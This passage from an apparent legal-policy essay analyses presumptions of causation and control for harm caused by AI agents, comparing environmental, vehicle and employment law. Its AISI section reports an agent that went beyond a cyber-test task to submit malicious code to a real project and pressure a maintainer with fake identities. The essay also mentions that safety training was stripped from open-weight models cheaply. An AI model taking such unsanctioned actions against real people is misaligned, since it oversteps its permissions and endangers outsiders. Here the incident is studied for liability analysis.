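Some explanations for the lack of cases reflect better on the Act. Operators may settle claims quietly, or comply with their permits more carefully because the Act rewards compliance. But better compliance would be hard to attribute to the Act, since authorities could already punish breaches. The Act most clearly encourages operators to carry out the required checks and keep the results.

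The German presumption also does not make claims much cheaper to decide. The court may need an expert to say whether the plant was capable of causing the damage, further evidence on how the plant was run, and then more expert evidence on what else might have caused the damage. The presumption was supposed to remove one difficult issue but has replaced it with three, and the claimant can lose the presumption on any of them.

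### Groningen: the cost of mass claims

Decades of gas extraction in Groningen, in the northern Netherlands, have caused earthquakes that crack houses. Cracks can also come from poor foundations, drying soil or age. Article 6:177a of the Dutch Civil Code therefore presumes that the extraction caused physical damage to a building if the damage is of a kind that extraction could reasonably have caused.

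Since July 2020 an independent public body, the Mining Damage Institute, has decided these claims, so residents do not have to sue the gas company. *Staat van Groningen en Noord-Drenthe* (2026) reports nearly 657,000 applications since 2018, of which the authorities granted more than 418,000, or 64%, and paid about €3.1 billion. Instituut Mijnbouwschade Groningen's *Jaarverslag IMG 2025* (2026) puts the total at €3.2 billion, including some smaller schemes. About €2.2 billion of this was for physical damage, the kind that the presumption covers. Most of the rest was for lost property value and distress.

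Deciding the claims has been expensive:

| Year | Compensation paid | Cost of handling claims | Cost per euro paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €606 million | €259 million | €0.43 |
| 2022 | €363 million | €225 million | €0.62 |
| 2023 | €310 million | €240 million | €0.78 |
| 2024 | €645 million | €250 million | €0.39 |
| 2025 | €640 million | €298 million | €0.47 |

Over the five years, the Institute spent almost €1.3 billion to pay out less than €2.6 billion, or about 50 cents for every euro.

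The yearly figures can mislead. When the cost per euro halved in 2024, Instituut Mijnbouwschade Groningen (2025) credited policy choices and technical measures, but its next annual report attributed the drop to timing. Residents could pause their claims in 2023 while they waited for better terms, but staff kept preparing the files, so the institute incurred the costs in 2023 and made many of the payments in 2024.

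A comparison of claims within 2025 is more revealing, because experts still investigated what had caused the damage in some cases, while the Institute paid a fixed sum in others without investigating the cause.

| 2025 | With an investigation of the cause | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 18,597 | 60,093 |
| Compensation paid | €287 million | €272 million |
| Cost per euro paid | €0.63 | €0.20 |
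| Average time to a decision | 239 days | 32 days |
| Decisions that led to an objection | 5.3% | 1.0% |

These figures imply that a decision cost about €9,700 with an investigation and about €900 without one. The gap overstates what the Institute saves by not investigating causation, because investigated claims tend to be larger. Most of the fixed payments were also top-ups, which raised the total for an address to €10,000 if it had previously received less, so an assessor had often seen the house already.

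Even so, the figures strongly favour fixed payments over investigation. Someone claiming for the first time can choose a fixed €10,000. On the 2025 averages, investigating such a claim instead would cost an extra €8,800, and would save the €10,000 only if the claim proved unfounded. Investigation would therefore save money only if almost nine in ten claims were unfounded. In 2025 the Institute refused about a quarter of the claims it investigated. The fixed payment may attract weaker claims, but it would have to attract a great many of them to make investigation worthwhile.

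The presumption did not produce these savings by itself. It determined who should win if the cause remained unclear, but the cause was still at issue in every claim, and experts had to inspect the cracks. By the time the presumption was adopted, extraction had gone on for decades, so it was also too late to do what the Pennsylvania drillers did and record the condition of each house beforehand.

Political pressure eventually led the government to go further than a presumption. In 2023 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had neglected residents' interests and owed the region a "debt of honour", according to Staatscourant (2025). In response, the government let the Institute repair up to €60,000 of damage without investigating the cause. The scheme began in July 2024 and has moved slowly so far. About 480 owners chose repair in 2025, and contractors hired by the owners themselves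 finished only 14 homes that year.

Simpler rules have not removed all mistakes. Very few of the people whom the Institute refused a fixed payment objected. By the end of 2025 it had fully upheld 232 of their objections and rejected 258, so nearly half of the decided cases succeeded.

Groningen residents are better off than people with mining damage elsewhere in the Netherlands. Under the national scheme, mining is often found to have caused only part of the damage. If it caused 40% of a crack, the owner still has to fill the whole crack. The government acknowledged in an answer to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2026) that the payment may then be too small for a proper repair.

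Gas extraction officially ended in 2024, according to Provincie Groningen's *Jaarstukken 2025 in 't kort* (2026). This is not good evidence that the presumption changed the gas company's conduct, because the earthquakes had made the field a national scandal and the government had its own reasons to close it. Damage has continued since extraction ended. A magnitude 3.4 earthquake in November 2025 led to almost 4,000 claims in ten days.

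### China: courts that ask for proof anyway

Article 1230 of China's Civil Code requires a polluter to prove that its conduct did not cause the harm. The Supreme People's Court has explained how a defendant can do this, according to BIICL's *Procedures and Evidence*, a comparison of 17 countries by a British legal research institute. The defendant can show that its pollutants never reached the place where the damage occurred, that the damage came first and the pollution did not make it worse, or that causation was impossible for some other reason. These tests are demanding, and a factory that merely identified another possible cause, as the German operator may, would fail them.

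Courts have often not applied the rule as written. *Adjudicating environmental tort cases in China* (Zhang, 2021) examined 513 court decisions under earlier versions of the rule. Judges usually cited the reversed burden of proof but in most cases still left the victim to prove causation. They also relied heavily on expert evaluation reports.

A duck farmer in Guizhou province sued three companies upstream after his ducks died in large numbers and tests found cyanide in their livers. According to the case summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the court held that the reversed burden of proof still required him to show a preliminary causal link, and he lost because he failed to show one.

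Some initial showing is reasonable, or anyone with a dead duck could sue every factory in the province. The difficulty is how much to require. McMullin's *Do Chinese Environmental Laws Work?* (2009) found four different answers in a study of 35 fishery pollution cases. Suppose a fish farmer finds dead fish downstream from a paper mill:

- Some courts shifted the burden once the farmer proved that the mill was polluting the environment.
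- Some required preliminary evidence that the mill had more likely than not polluted the water and caused the loss.
- Some required proof of a measurable loss caused by pollution, plus a possible source at the right time and place.
- Some required direct evidence that pollution had caused the loss.

The second version makes the presumption almost useless, because a farmer who can show that the mill more likely than not caused the loss would prove causation in an ordinary negligence claim in America or England anyway. The third is the most sensible, since the farmer has to prove something a fish farmer can find out, that pollution killed the fish, and the mill has to explain where its own waste went.

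McMullin was nevertheless fairly positive about the law itself. Large fish farms could usually afford the court fees and obtain an official inspection report, and the law then generally worked for them. Small farmers tended to drop out earlier, either for lack of money or because local governments protected factories they depended on.

People whose health has suffered fare worse in court than fish farmers. *Empirical study of the dilemma regarding preliminary proof of causality and methods* (Sun and Sun, 2020) concludes that litigation has not protected victims effectively because their burden of proof remains heavy. A lawyer writing for Dialogue Earth spent three years trying to persuade a court in Hunan to hear a case against a mining company. The court refused because it feared that other victims would sue too.

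Some Chinese victims have been paid, mainly those with money and physical evidence. Because cases rely on expert reports, the rule has probably saved these victims little expense. There is also little sign that it changed how polluters behaved. McMullin's study cites official figures of 1,242 fishery pollution accidents in 2001 and 1,442 in 2007, though industry was growing quickly and might have caused more without the rule. McMullin also describes factories that took steps to hide their pollution. Hiding it makes sense if the court waits for the victim's evidence, but it would be a poor strategy under a properly applied reversal of the burden of proof, because a factory with no record of its discharges could not prove where they went.

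China recently adopted an Ecological and Environmental Code. Carnwath and Zhu (2026) expect the code to reinforce the courts' current approach to climate cases more than change it. That does not suggest judges will soon become bolder in ordinary pollution cases.

### Why the results differ

The most useful difference between these rules is what claimants must show at the start. A family in Pennsylvania must show that their water is polluted and that the distance and timing fall within the rule's limits. In Germany and China, triggering the presumption requires a scientific judgement, which the company can dispute and which gives a cautious judge a reason to demand more evidence. The Pennsylvania rule is simpler, but its results are arbitrary because nothing in the geology changes at 2,500 feet.

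In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice took a middle course by allowing authorities enforcing environmental law to presume, on certain evidence, that a plant caused pollution. According to Umweltbundesamt's *Umweltschutz durch Umwelthaftung*, the evidence the court had in mind was that the plant is close to the pollution and that the pollutants match substances the plant uses. Both facts are fairly easy to check, and together they are much better evidence than distance alone. An entry for frozen pipes in an American-style list would similarly combine the timing with the type of damage.

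The proof a company needs to rebut the presumption matters just as much. Pennsylvania requires it to show an actual alternative cause, while Germany accepts a possible one. Germany also lets the company avoid the presumption of causation by showing that it complied with the law, though compliance is relevant to fault rather than causation. That exemption would be especially generous if applied to AI agents. A developer could meet every legal requirement and still supply a model that turns off the heating in January, and its compliance would be no evidence that the old valve was to blame.

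It also helps claimants if a public body investigates. The Pennsylvania department and the Dutch institute can send someone to inspect the well or the crack, whereas the duck farmer had to build a case against three companies by himself. But Groningen had advantages that no statute can supply: one gas field, hundreds of thousands of similar claims, and a government that accepted a moral debt. AI agents come from many companies and do many kinds of damage, so a Dutch-style institute would suit them only if one model caused the same harm to many people at once.

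Pennsylvania's baseline test is the easiest feature to copy, and it works because the company knows in advance which evidence will clear it. For AI agents, logs or an inspection before the agent takes over a house could serve a similar purpose. If a dated photograph of a corroded valve could rebut the presumption, the deployer would have good reason to check the plumbing before connecting the agent to the boiler. It might then tell the householder to replace the valve, which would prevent a leak into the neighbour's home. But it might also keep the photograph to itself, so the law would need to make the deployer share it, as Pennsylvania does with water tests.

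Costs like the Dutch ones are too high for small losses. A neighbour's €40,000 of water damage can justify a €9,700 investigation, but €300 lost on a booking or payment made by an AI agent cannot. Even the Institute's simplest procedure would cost three times the €300 loss. No presumption about causation will help people with such small losses much if somebody still has to decide each claim individually.

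## Presuming that the developer had control

Suppose the neighbour proves that the agent turned off the heating, that doing so in January was careless, and that the old valve would have held in a heated house. The claim could still fail, because the neighbour also has to show who is legally responsible for what the agent did. The developer would blame the deployer for connecting the model to a boiler, the deployer would blame the developer for supplying a model that didn't account for the weather, and both would blame the householder for telling an agent to cut the bills and then leaving for two weeks.

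A presumption of control would settle this argument, at least provisionally. Control is separate from fault. A developer that skips safety tests and then publishes its model for anyone to download has been careless but cannot stop what the model does afterwards. A company that watches its agent closely may be fully in control and still have an accident.

### Six kinds of control

Several parties usually share control of an agent:

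| Kind of control | Who usually has it | In the burst-pipe case |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | How literally the model takes an order to save money |
| Default safeguards | Developer, though a deployer may change them | Whether the model asks before doing something risky |
| Permissions | Deployer | Whether the agent can switch the boiler off completely |
| Instructions | Deployer and user | "Keep the bills down" |
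| Monitoring | Deployer, and the developer if it hosts the model | Whether anyone notices the house getting colder |
| Power to stop the agent | Deployer and user, and the developer if it hosts the model | Whether anyone can turn the heating back on in time |

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer, so it keeps some control after the sale. But it handles requests from many customers and may not realise that a particular request concerns an empty house in freezing weather.

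Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, divide control similarly but add the integrator, which decides how a system fits into a customer's work. They would distribute legal responsibility according to what each party shapes. *Operational Agency* proposes doing this by drawing a graph of how developers, fine-tuners (companies that train a finished model further), deployers and users influenced the outcome. Either approach could produce a fair division once the court has the evidence, but the neighbour needs a rule for deciding the case when much of that evidence is missing.

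The harmful action may also be one that nobody chose. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) points out that a user may not have fully chosen an agent's course, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao separates this "autonomous drift" from cases where a person uses the agent as a mere tool or plans the action with it. The burst pipe looks most like drift, since the householder was trying to lower the bills and nobody wanted the house to freeze.

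### California's ban on blaming the machine

If nobody chose an agent's action, a company might argue that the agent is to blame. After its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, for example, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, as Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* recounts.

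Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). According to Baker Botts, the law applies to everyone from the developer of the underlying model to the business that deploys the finished product.

The ban matters because a careless defendant can sometimes escape liability if an independent event came between its carelessness and the harm. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes a company that skips safety tests to save money and then releases navigation software for self-driving cars. At an unmarked road closure, the software accelerates instead of stopping, and the car injures a pedestrian. Under the ban, the company can't argue that the software's decision was an independent cause. But the pedestrian must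 still prove every element of negligence, and the company may argue that the carmaker was also at fault for leaving out a manual override.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability and would eliminate arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text, however, expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

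A better criticism is that AB 316 may change little. The Assembly's analysts acknowledged that no court had tested the autonomy defence, and Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected it anyway. Developers also can't plead that the model acted on its own, but they can still plead, often on the same facts, that nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

AB 316 also doesn't help an injured person choose among defendants. If the pipe had burst at Lake Tahoe, the law would have stopped the developer, the deployer and the householder from blaming the agent, but not from blaming one another.

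### Why an agent is not like an employee

Gervais and Nay think existing law can connect an agent's conduct to a person or company. They separate three questions that people often confuse when arguing about AI: whether an AI system is a legal person (status), who the law should treat as having done what the system did (attribution), and how insurance and regulation should deal with the risk (governance). Courts attribute intentions to companies even though companies have no minds. A court could therefore attribute an agent's conduct to a company without deciding that the agent is a person or has a mind.

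Under one proposal, a court would consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how far the system departed from its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was.

One experiment tested whether an agent would persist in setting up a web server despite deliberately introduced faults, such as missing software and blocked files. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In a second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and often invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. These results make it harder for a company to claim surprise when its agent pursues a goal too far, but they do not show which company should be held responsible.

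For harm to outsiders, Gervais and Nay favour *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers answer for their employees. They argue that an employer who gives an employee wide discretion accepts more risk, and that the same should apply to someone who gives an AI agent a broad instruction. The household instruction "Keep the bills down" is very broad.

However, the rule requires a tort by the employee. Like the UK Taskforce, LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* concludes that an AI agent cannot commit one because it has no legal duty to breach. A legislature could instead tell courts to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. LawAI would prefer in some cases to impose legal duties on agents, partly because they may do things no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. The comparison with a human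 works well enough for an agent running a boiler, since anyone can judge a caretaker who turned off the heating in January. The comparison would be much harder to make for the 1,200 agents that used OpenAI's unauthorised message board.

Identifying the employer is harder. An ordinary employer chooses, trains, instructs and supervises its workers, and can dismiss them. With an AI agent, the developer does the training, the deployer sets the permissions and the user gives the instructions. Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, lacks adequate tools for this technology, though Lee would adapt it rather than abandon it. Labour law has tests for deciding who controls a worker, but they too were designed for people. A rule that makes the employer pay cannot help the neighbour until somebody decides which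 of the three is the employer.

### Naming the responsible party in advance

Laws on self-driving vehicles avoid much of this argument by making someone responsible before an accident happens. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if an "authorised self-driving entity" takes responsibility for how it drives. The entity may be the carmaker or the company that developed the driving software, and it must be of good repute and financially sound. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but must take over when the vehicle gives a proper warning. If nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

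Compensation depends on an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. If the owner tampered with the software, the insurer still has to pay an injured pedestrian first, but may be able to recover the money from the owner.

Other places have different rules for self-driving vehicles. Germany makes the vehicle's keeper strictly liable, as it does for ordinary cars. Texas decided in 2017 to treat the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator, but only under traffic law. All these rules let people identify a responsible party without studying the software.

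None of them is a rebuttable presumption, and they rely on arrangements that most AI agents lack. Cars have number plates, compulsory insurance and an authority that must approve them for the road. A home-management agent has none of these, and its deployer may replace the underlying model overnight. A presumption could serve as a rough substitute for these arrangements until legislators require agents to be registered and insured.

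### How a presumption of developer control might work

The presumption could apply once the claimant proves that an AI agent took the harmful action and that the agent ran on the defendant's model. The court would then presume that the developer controlled the agent, and would judge the action as if the developer's own staff had carried it out. The claimant would still have to prove that the action was careless by human standards and that it caused the damage.

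The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that another party did one of the following:

- removed safeguards that would probably have prevented the action;
- retrained the model in a way that made the action more likely;
- gave the agent excessive permissions, without which it could not have caused the harm.

Each defence must be connected to the harm. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility for the burst pipe because the deployer had retrained the model to write in Dutch. If both versions of the model still exist, an expert could test them in the same simulated winter to see whether the retraining made a difference.

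"Excessive" needs a definition too. Courts should compare the permissions with the uses that the developer promoted or knew about, rather than rely on the developer's terms of use. Otherwise, a developer could advertise its model for home automation but forbid customers in the small print to connect it to heating. A developer that supplied a ready-made connection to boilers should not be able to object that a customer used it.

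The developer could reasonably bear the burden of persuasion here, as drillers do in Pennsylvania. Records can usually establish whether somebody switched off a safeguard on 3 January, whereas deciding whether a developer took enough care requires judgement. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, list the useful evidence: access controls, points at which a human had to approve an action, logs, test results and the configuration at the time. They also advise defendants to show whether somebody else altered or misused the system.

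The deployer holds much of this evidence and would have little reason to give it to the developer. If both companies are defendants, the court could presume that each had control until it shows otherwise, as in *Ybarra*.

### The burst pipe and open-weight models

In the burst-pipe case, the developer could probably rebut the presumption quickly by pointing out that no minimum temperature had been set. That should be enough if the developer had never promoted its model for controlling boilers. The neighbour would then have to pursue the deployer, having spent time and money on the wrong company. The result would be different if the developer itself sold the home-management agent, because it would have set the permissions as well.

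Presuming that the developer had control is harder to justify for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer controls the training and the original safeguards, but it usually cannot monitor a downloaded copy or stop it. Other people can also remove the safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models for less than $200.

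Suppose an unknown person downloads an open-weight model and uses it to build an agent that destroys a family's photographs. The family can identify the model from traces the agent left, but cannot find the person. If the law presumes that the developer had control and gives it the burden of persuasion, the developer must prove what a stranger did to a copy it has never seen. It would often lose, which would make the presumption close to strict liability. But if the developer could rebut the presumption merely by pointing out that anyone can modify the model, the presumption would never help the family.

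A better rule for open-weight models would presume control only over the model as the developer released it. The claimant would have to show that the unmodified model behaves as the agent did when given similar tools and instructions. The claimant's expert can download the model and test it without the developer's help, which makes this easier to show.

If the unmodified model refuses to delete the photographs in nearly every test, somebody probably changed it, and the developer should not be held responsible for the change. But a developer that published a model knowing that its safeguards could be removed so easily might still have been careless, and the family could try to prove that in an ordinary negligence claim.

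### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. Some instead took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

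Nobody therefore has an obvious claim for damages. But suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had wiped the computer of someone who used the software. A presumption of developer control would apply to Anthropic, which developed the model. Anthropic would have a strong reply, because AISI had most of the other kinds of control. AISI wrote the task and gave the agents open access to the internet. It was responsible for monitoring them and stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert. In some runs it had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

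The missing safeguards give Anthropic only a limited defence. AISI says it deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also describes the safeguards used on its general-release models as disabled. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic itself supplies Mythos 5 without those filters through an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. A developer that supplies a model without a safeguard, or agrees to its removal, should not be able to claim that somebody else removed it. But AISI knew the model lacked these filters, so it should answer for how it used the model.

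Training matters too. AISI tested seven models on the challenge, and the results differed widely:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If open internet access alone explained what happened, the models should have behaved more alike. The comparison is rough because some runs had faulty instructions and some agents reused accounts left by earlier agents. The other models may also have been less able to carry out an attack.

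Later experiments provide better evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. In its summary of this work, AISI (2026) treats alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as intended or respect its limits, as one of the causes of the incident.

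Both organisations had some control over what happened, Anthropic through its training and AISI through the wide permissions it granted and its other actions. The law should therefore neither clear Anthropic completely nor hold it solely responsible. If a developer's own training or safeguards contributed to the harm, the three defences should reduce its share of liability but not remove it. The injured person could collect from either organisation, and the two could settle afterwards how to divide the cost.

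A presumption of control would have added almost nothing after the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI was both developer and deployer.

### The case for presuming deployer control

In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents are "agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them as such. A company that hires human writers is liable for their inaccuracies. If it could avoid that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace careful writers with error-prone software. Schneier discusses a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The ruling fits his argument, but Google both develops and deploys the summaries, so the court did not have to choose between holding a developer or a separate deployer responsible.

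Starting with the deployer is also practical. The neighbour can find out who sold the home-management agent by asking the householder, but may have no idea whose model it runs on. The deployer decides what the agent can access and can usually stop it. The deployer also has the records needed to rebut the presumption, such as those of the agent's permissions and any changes to the model. A developer trying to rebut it would have to get those records from somebody else.

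The main objection is that a deployer may be a small company that cannot inspect a model trained by a much larger one. Baker Botts notes that AB 316 applies to deployers even if they can see little of how the model works, and suggests that they check how their contracts handle lawsuits over the AI. But a small deployer may not be able to get a large developer to promise to reimburse it, and could then end up paying for flaws it could neither find nor fix.

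The deployer should therefore be able to shift the presumption of control to the developer by proving that it kept the developer's safeguards, did not retrain the model in a way that contributed to the harm, and gave the agent only permissions that the developer had recommended. This would protect a deployer that followed the developer's instructions, while one that connected a general-purpose model to a boiler on its own initiative would be responsible for the resulting harm.

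In the burst-pipe case, the neighbour would sue the deployer first. If the deployer could show that the developer had recommended full control of the boiler with no minimum temperature, the neighbour could then sue the developer without having to investigate the model. The neighbour should also be able to sue the developer directly if the deployer has gone out of business, which is a real possibility for a small software company facing a €40,000 claim. The developer could still cite the missing minimum temperature in its defence, so the neighbour might recover nothing unless the deployer had been insured.

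## The record in employment status

The closest precedent for a presumption of developer control is the experience of several courts and legislatures that have presumed courier companies to be employers. They were responding to companies that can set drivers' pay, tell them where to go and drop those they dislike, all through an app, and still say that the drivers work for themselves. A developer that trained an agent and can cut off its access is in a similar position when it says that someone else was in charge.

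The companies have good reason to resist, because an employer may owe a minimum wage, overtime, sick pay and insurance contributions, while a business that hires a contractor owes almost none of these. *EPI comment on New Jersey’s proposed regulation*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours stricter rules, estimates that a typical truck driver loses between $12,938 and $21,533 a year by working as a contractor instead of an employee.

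### The ABC test

In 2004 Dynamex, an American same-day courier firm, turned all its Californian drivers from employees into contractors to save money. The drivers now had to supply their own vehicles, pay for fuel and tolls, and buy Dynamex shirts. Charles Lee, a driver who worked for the company for 15 days, sued in April 2005, arguing that the drivers did essentially the same job as before the change.

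Thirteen years later, the courts were still deciding which test should apply to him. Under California's older test, from 1989, a court weighed a long list of factors, none of them decisive. The California Supreme Court's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2018) criticized such tests because workers and companies cannot tell in advance how a worker will be classified, and because a company can arrange its working conditions to avoid having its workers classified as employees.

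For claims about minimum pay, hours and basic working conditions, the judges adopted the ABC test, which some other states already used. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these things:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
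- C: the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

The worker has to prove little more than having worked for the company. The company has the burden of persuasion on all three parts.

Part B is usually the hardest to satisfy. A shop can hire a plumber as a contractor because it does not sell plumbing, but a courier firm can hardly claim that delivering parcels is outside its usual business. Part B does not depend on control, so a company cannot satisfy it by giving its drivers more freedom.

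A company can fail Part A even if it never watches anybody work. The Californian judges cited a Vermont case about people who knitted children's clothes at home, on their own machines and at hours they chose. The clothing company supplied the yarn and the patterns. Vermont's highest court held that the company had not shown that the knitters were free of its control, because the patterns dictated how they knitted. Training a model is a similar kind of control, since the developer is absent when the agent acts but has already shaped how it acts. The comparison is limited because a pattern covers every stitch, while the developer of a general-purpose model may have specified nothing about boilers.

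### AB 5 and Proposition 22

In September 2019 California's legislature passed AB 5, which extended the ABC test to the state's entire Labor Code and to unemployment insurance. It exempted 57 occupations and industries, including doctors, lawyers and architects. A year later, after complaints from musicians, writers and translators, among others, a second law raised the number of exemptions to 109. In *Vazquez v. Jan-Pro Franchising International, Inc*, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye explained that the *Dynamex* decision also applied to work done before it, in cases that were not yet final.

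Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers as contractors, but Uber changed its app. In early 2020 it began showing Californian drivers more information about a trip before they accepted it, and it tested a feature that let some of them set their own fares. Both changes made the drivers look more independent under part A, but neither addressed part B.

The state sued the two companies in May 2020. By August a court had ruled that they were not exempt, and both were considering halting all operations in California. The American Action Forum's *Assessing The Consequences of Worker Reclassification in California* (2020), which is critical of AB 5, put the number of drivers affected at up to a million.

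Voters ended the dispute in November 2020 by approving Proposition 22, which Uber, Lyft and other app companies had spent about $200 million promoting. The measure lets the companies treat their drivers as contractors in return for a wage floor, accident insurance and, for drivers who work at least 15 hours a week, help with the cost of health insurance. In 2021 Uber withdrew the feature that let drivers set fares. The California Supreme Court upheld Proposition 22 in 2024.

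The presumption's best-known targets therefore escaped it within about fourteen months of AB 5's passage. Uber's changes to its app also suggest that a developer facing a presumption based on signs of control might alter those signs, and might restore them once the legal danger had passed.

### What AB 5 did to jobs

Supporters of AB 5 expected companies to turn contractors into employees, while opponents expected companies to stop hiring them. Some companies did stop, including Vox Media, which cut about 200 part-time freelancers and cited the law.

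The main attempt to measure the overall effect comes from the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that generally favours free markets. In *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification*, Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues (2024) used monthly survey data from January 2011 to September 2023. They compared how employment in the occupations covered by AB 5 changed in California and in 15 other states and Washington, D.C., which had kept a looser test. They associated any larger fall in California after September 2019 with AB 5.

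On this measure, self-employment fell by 10.5% and total employment by 4.4%. The number of employees did not change significantly, so companies do not seem to have converted many contractors into employees.

These figures are harder to interpret than they look. In the data, self-employed people were only about 9% of workers in an average occupation. Losing a tenth of them would reduce total employment by about 1%, so most of the 4.4% would have to come from people who were already employees. (The percentages are averages across occupations and need not add up exactly.) The results look stranger still when the researchers divide the occupations by how common self-employment was in 2018:

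| Self-employment in the occupation | Employees | Self-employed | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Second quarter | −11.5% | −6.7% | −10.6% |
| Third quarter | −5.6% | −27.9% | −7.3% |
| Highest quarter | +10.2% | −17.7% | No significant change |

In the highest quarter, where AB 5 should have mattered most, the result is roughly what its supporters wanted. Self-employment fell, the number of employees rose and total employment held steady. The largest loss of employees, more than a tenth, was in the second quarter of occupations. Self-employment was fairly rare there, so a law about contractors is unlikely to be the cause. Something else may have affected Californian jobs after September 2019. The pandemic began a few months later, but the researchers got similar results when they left out its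 first two years.

Palagashvili and colleagues are cautious about inferring cause and effect. The survey was not designed to count people by state and occupation, and it records only a person's main source of income, so it misses anyone who drives for an app after another job. In some versions of the analysis, California was already following a different trend from the other states before AB 5.

Heidi Shierholz, the president of the Economic Policy Institute, objected that if companies stopped using contractors, the number of employees should rise or at least not fall. *Study Finds that Outlawing Work Reduces Employment*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, replies that companies without contractors might do less business and so need fewer employees too. That could happen at a magazine that relies on freelance writers, but it is a much weaker explanation for occupations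 with few contractors to lose.

A newer study covers nine states with ABC tests and uses data from 1990 to 2024. *The Impact of ABC Tests on Labor Markets* (Palagashvili and Sharfuddin, 2025), a preview of that study, reports that the tests reduced self-employment by 6.43%, the number of employees by 4.73% and total employment by 4.79%. It calls these effects causal, a claim the 2024 paper did not make about its own results. Studying several states that adopted the test at different times is a better design than studying one state that adopted it just before a pandemic.

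Some doubts remain. In an earlier version of the results, which Palagashvili (2024) presented in October 2024, self-employment fell by 4–9% in the first two years, but the long-run effect was small and not statistically significant. In the 2025 version, statistically significant declines last 15 years. It is also uncertain when the tests began in some states. In *The Labor Market Effects of Codifying the New Jersey ABC Test*, Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025) estimated New Jersey's losses by treating 1995 as the year the test began, although their source shows only that it had applied to wage claims since "at least" then. New Jersey had used an ABC test for unemployment insurance since 1936.

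The same comment miscalculates how common misclassification is. In random audits, state governments find that companies misclassify 1–4% of all workers, and Palagashvili and Sharfuddin conclude from this that at least 95% of contractors are genuine. But most workers are not contractors. If one worker in ten is, then misclassifying 1–4% of all workers means misclassifying roughly 10–40% of contractors.

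AB 5 probably reduced self-employment in the occupations it covered, since that was the law's purpose and most estimates agree that it did. The evidence that it destroyed employees' jobs is weak. These effects don't predict what a presumption would do to AI companies, whose costs have little to do with overtime or sick pay. AB 5 is more useful as a lesson about breadth, because its presumption covered many people who were not part of the original problem, and the legislature then spent a year writing exemptions for them.

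Seven American states weakened or repealed their ABC tests in the decade to 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute. But the New Jersey Department of Labor (2026) later issued rules confirming that the company has the burden of proof. Before issuing the rules, which have been in force since 1 October, the department removed some examples that businesses had objected to.

### Spain's riders' law

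Spain chose a much narrower presumption. Its Supreme Court ruled in September 2020 that a courier for the delivery company Glovo was an employee. The government then negotiated a "riders' law" with unions and employers' associations, and the law took effect in August 2021. It presumes employment when people deliver goods to consumers and a company directly or indirectly organises, directs or controls the work through an algorithm on a digital platform. Companies must also tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

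The trigger refers to managing people by software, so a company could not avoid it merely by having no human supervisors. The main delivery companies nevertheless reacted in four different ways:

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| Just Eat | Employed couriers and signed a collective agreement with the unions |
| Deliveroo | Left Spain in November 2021 |
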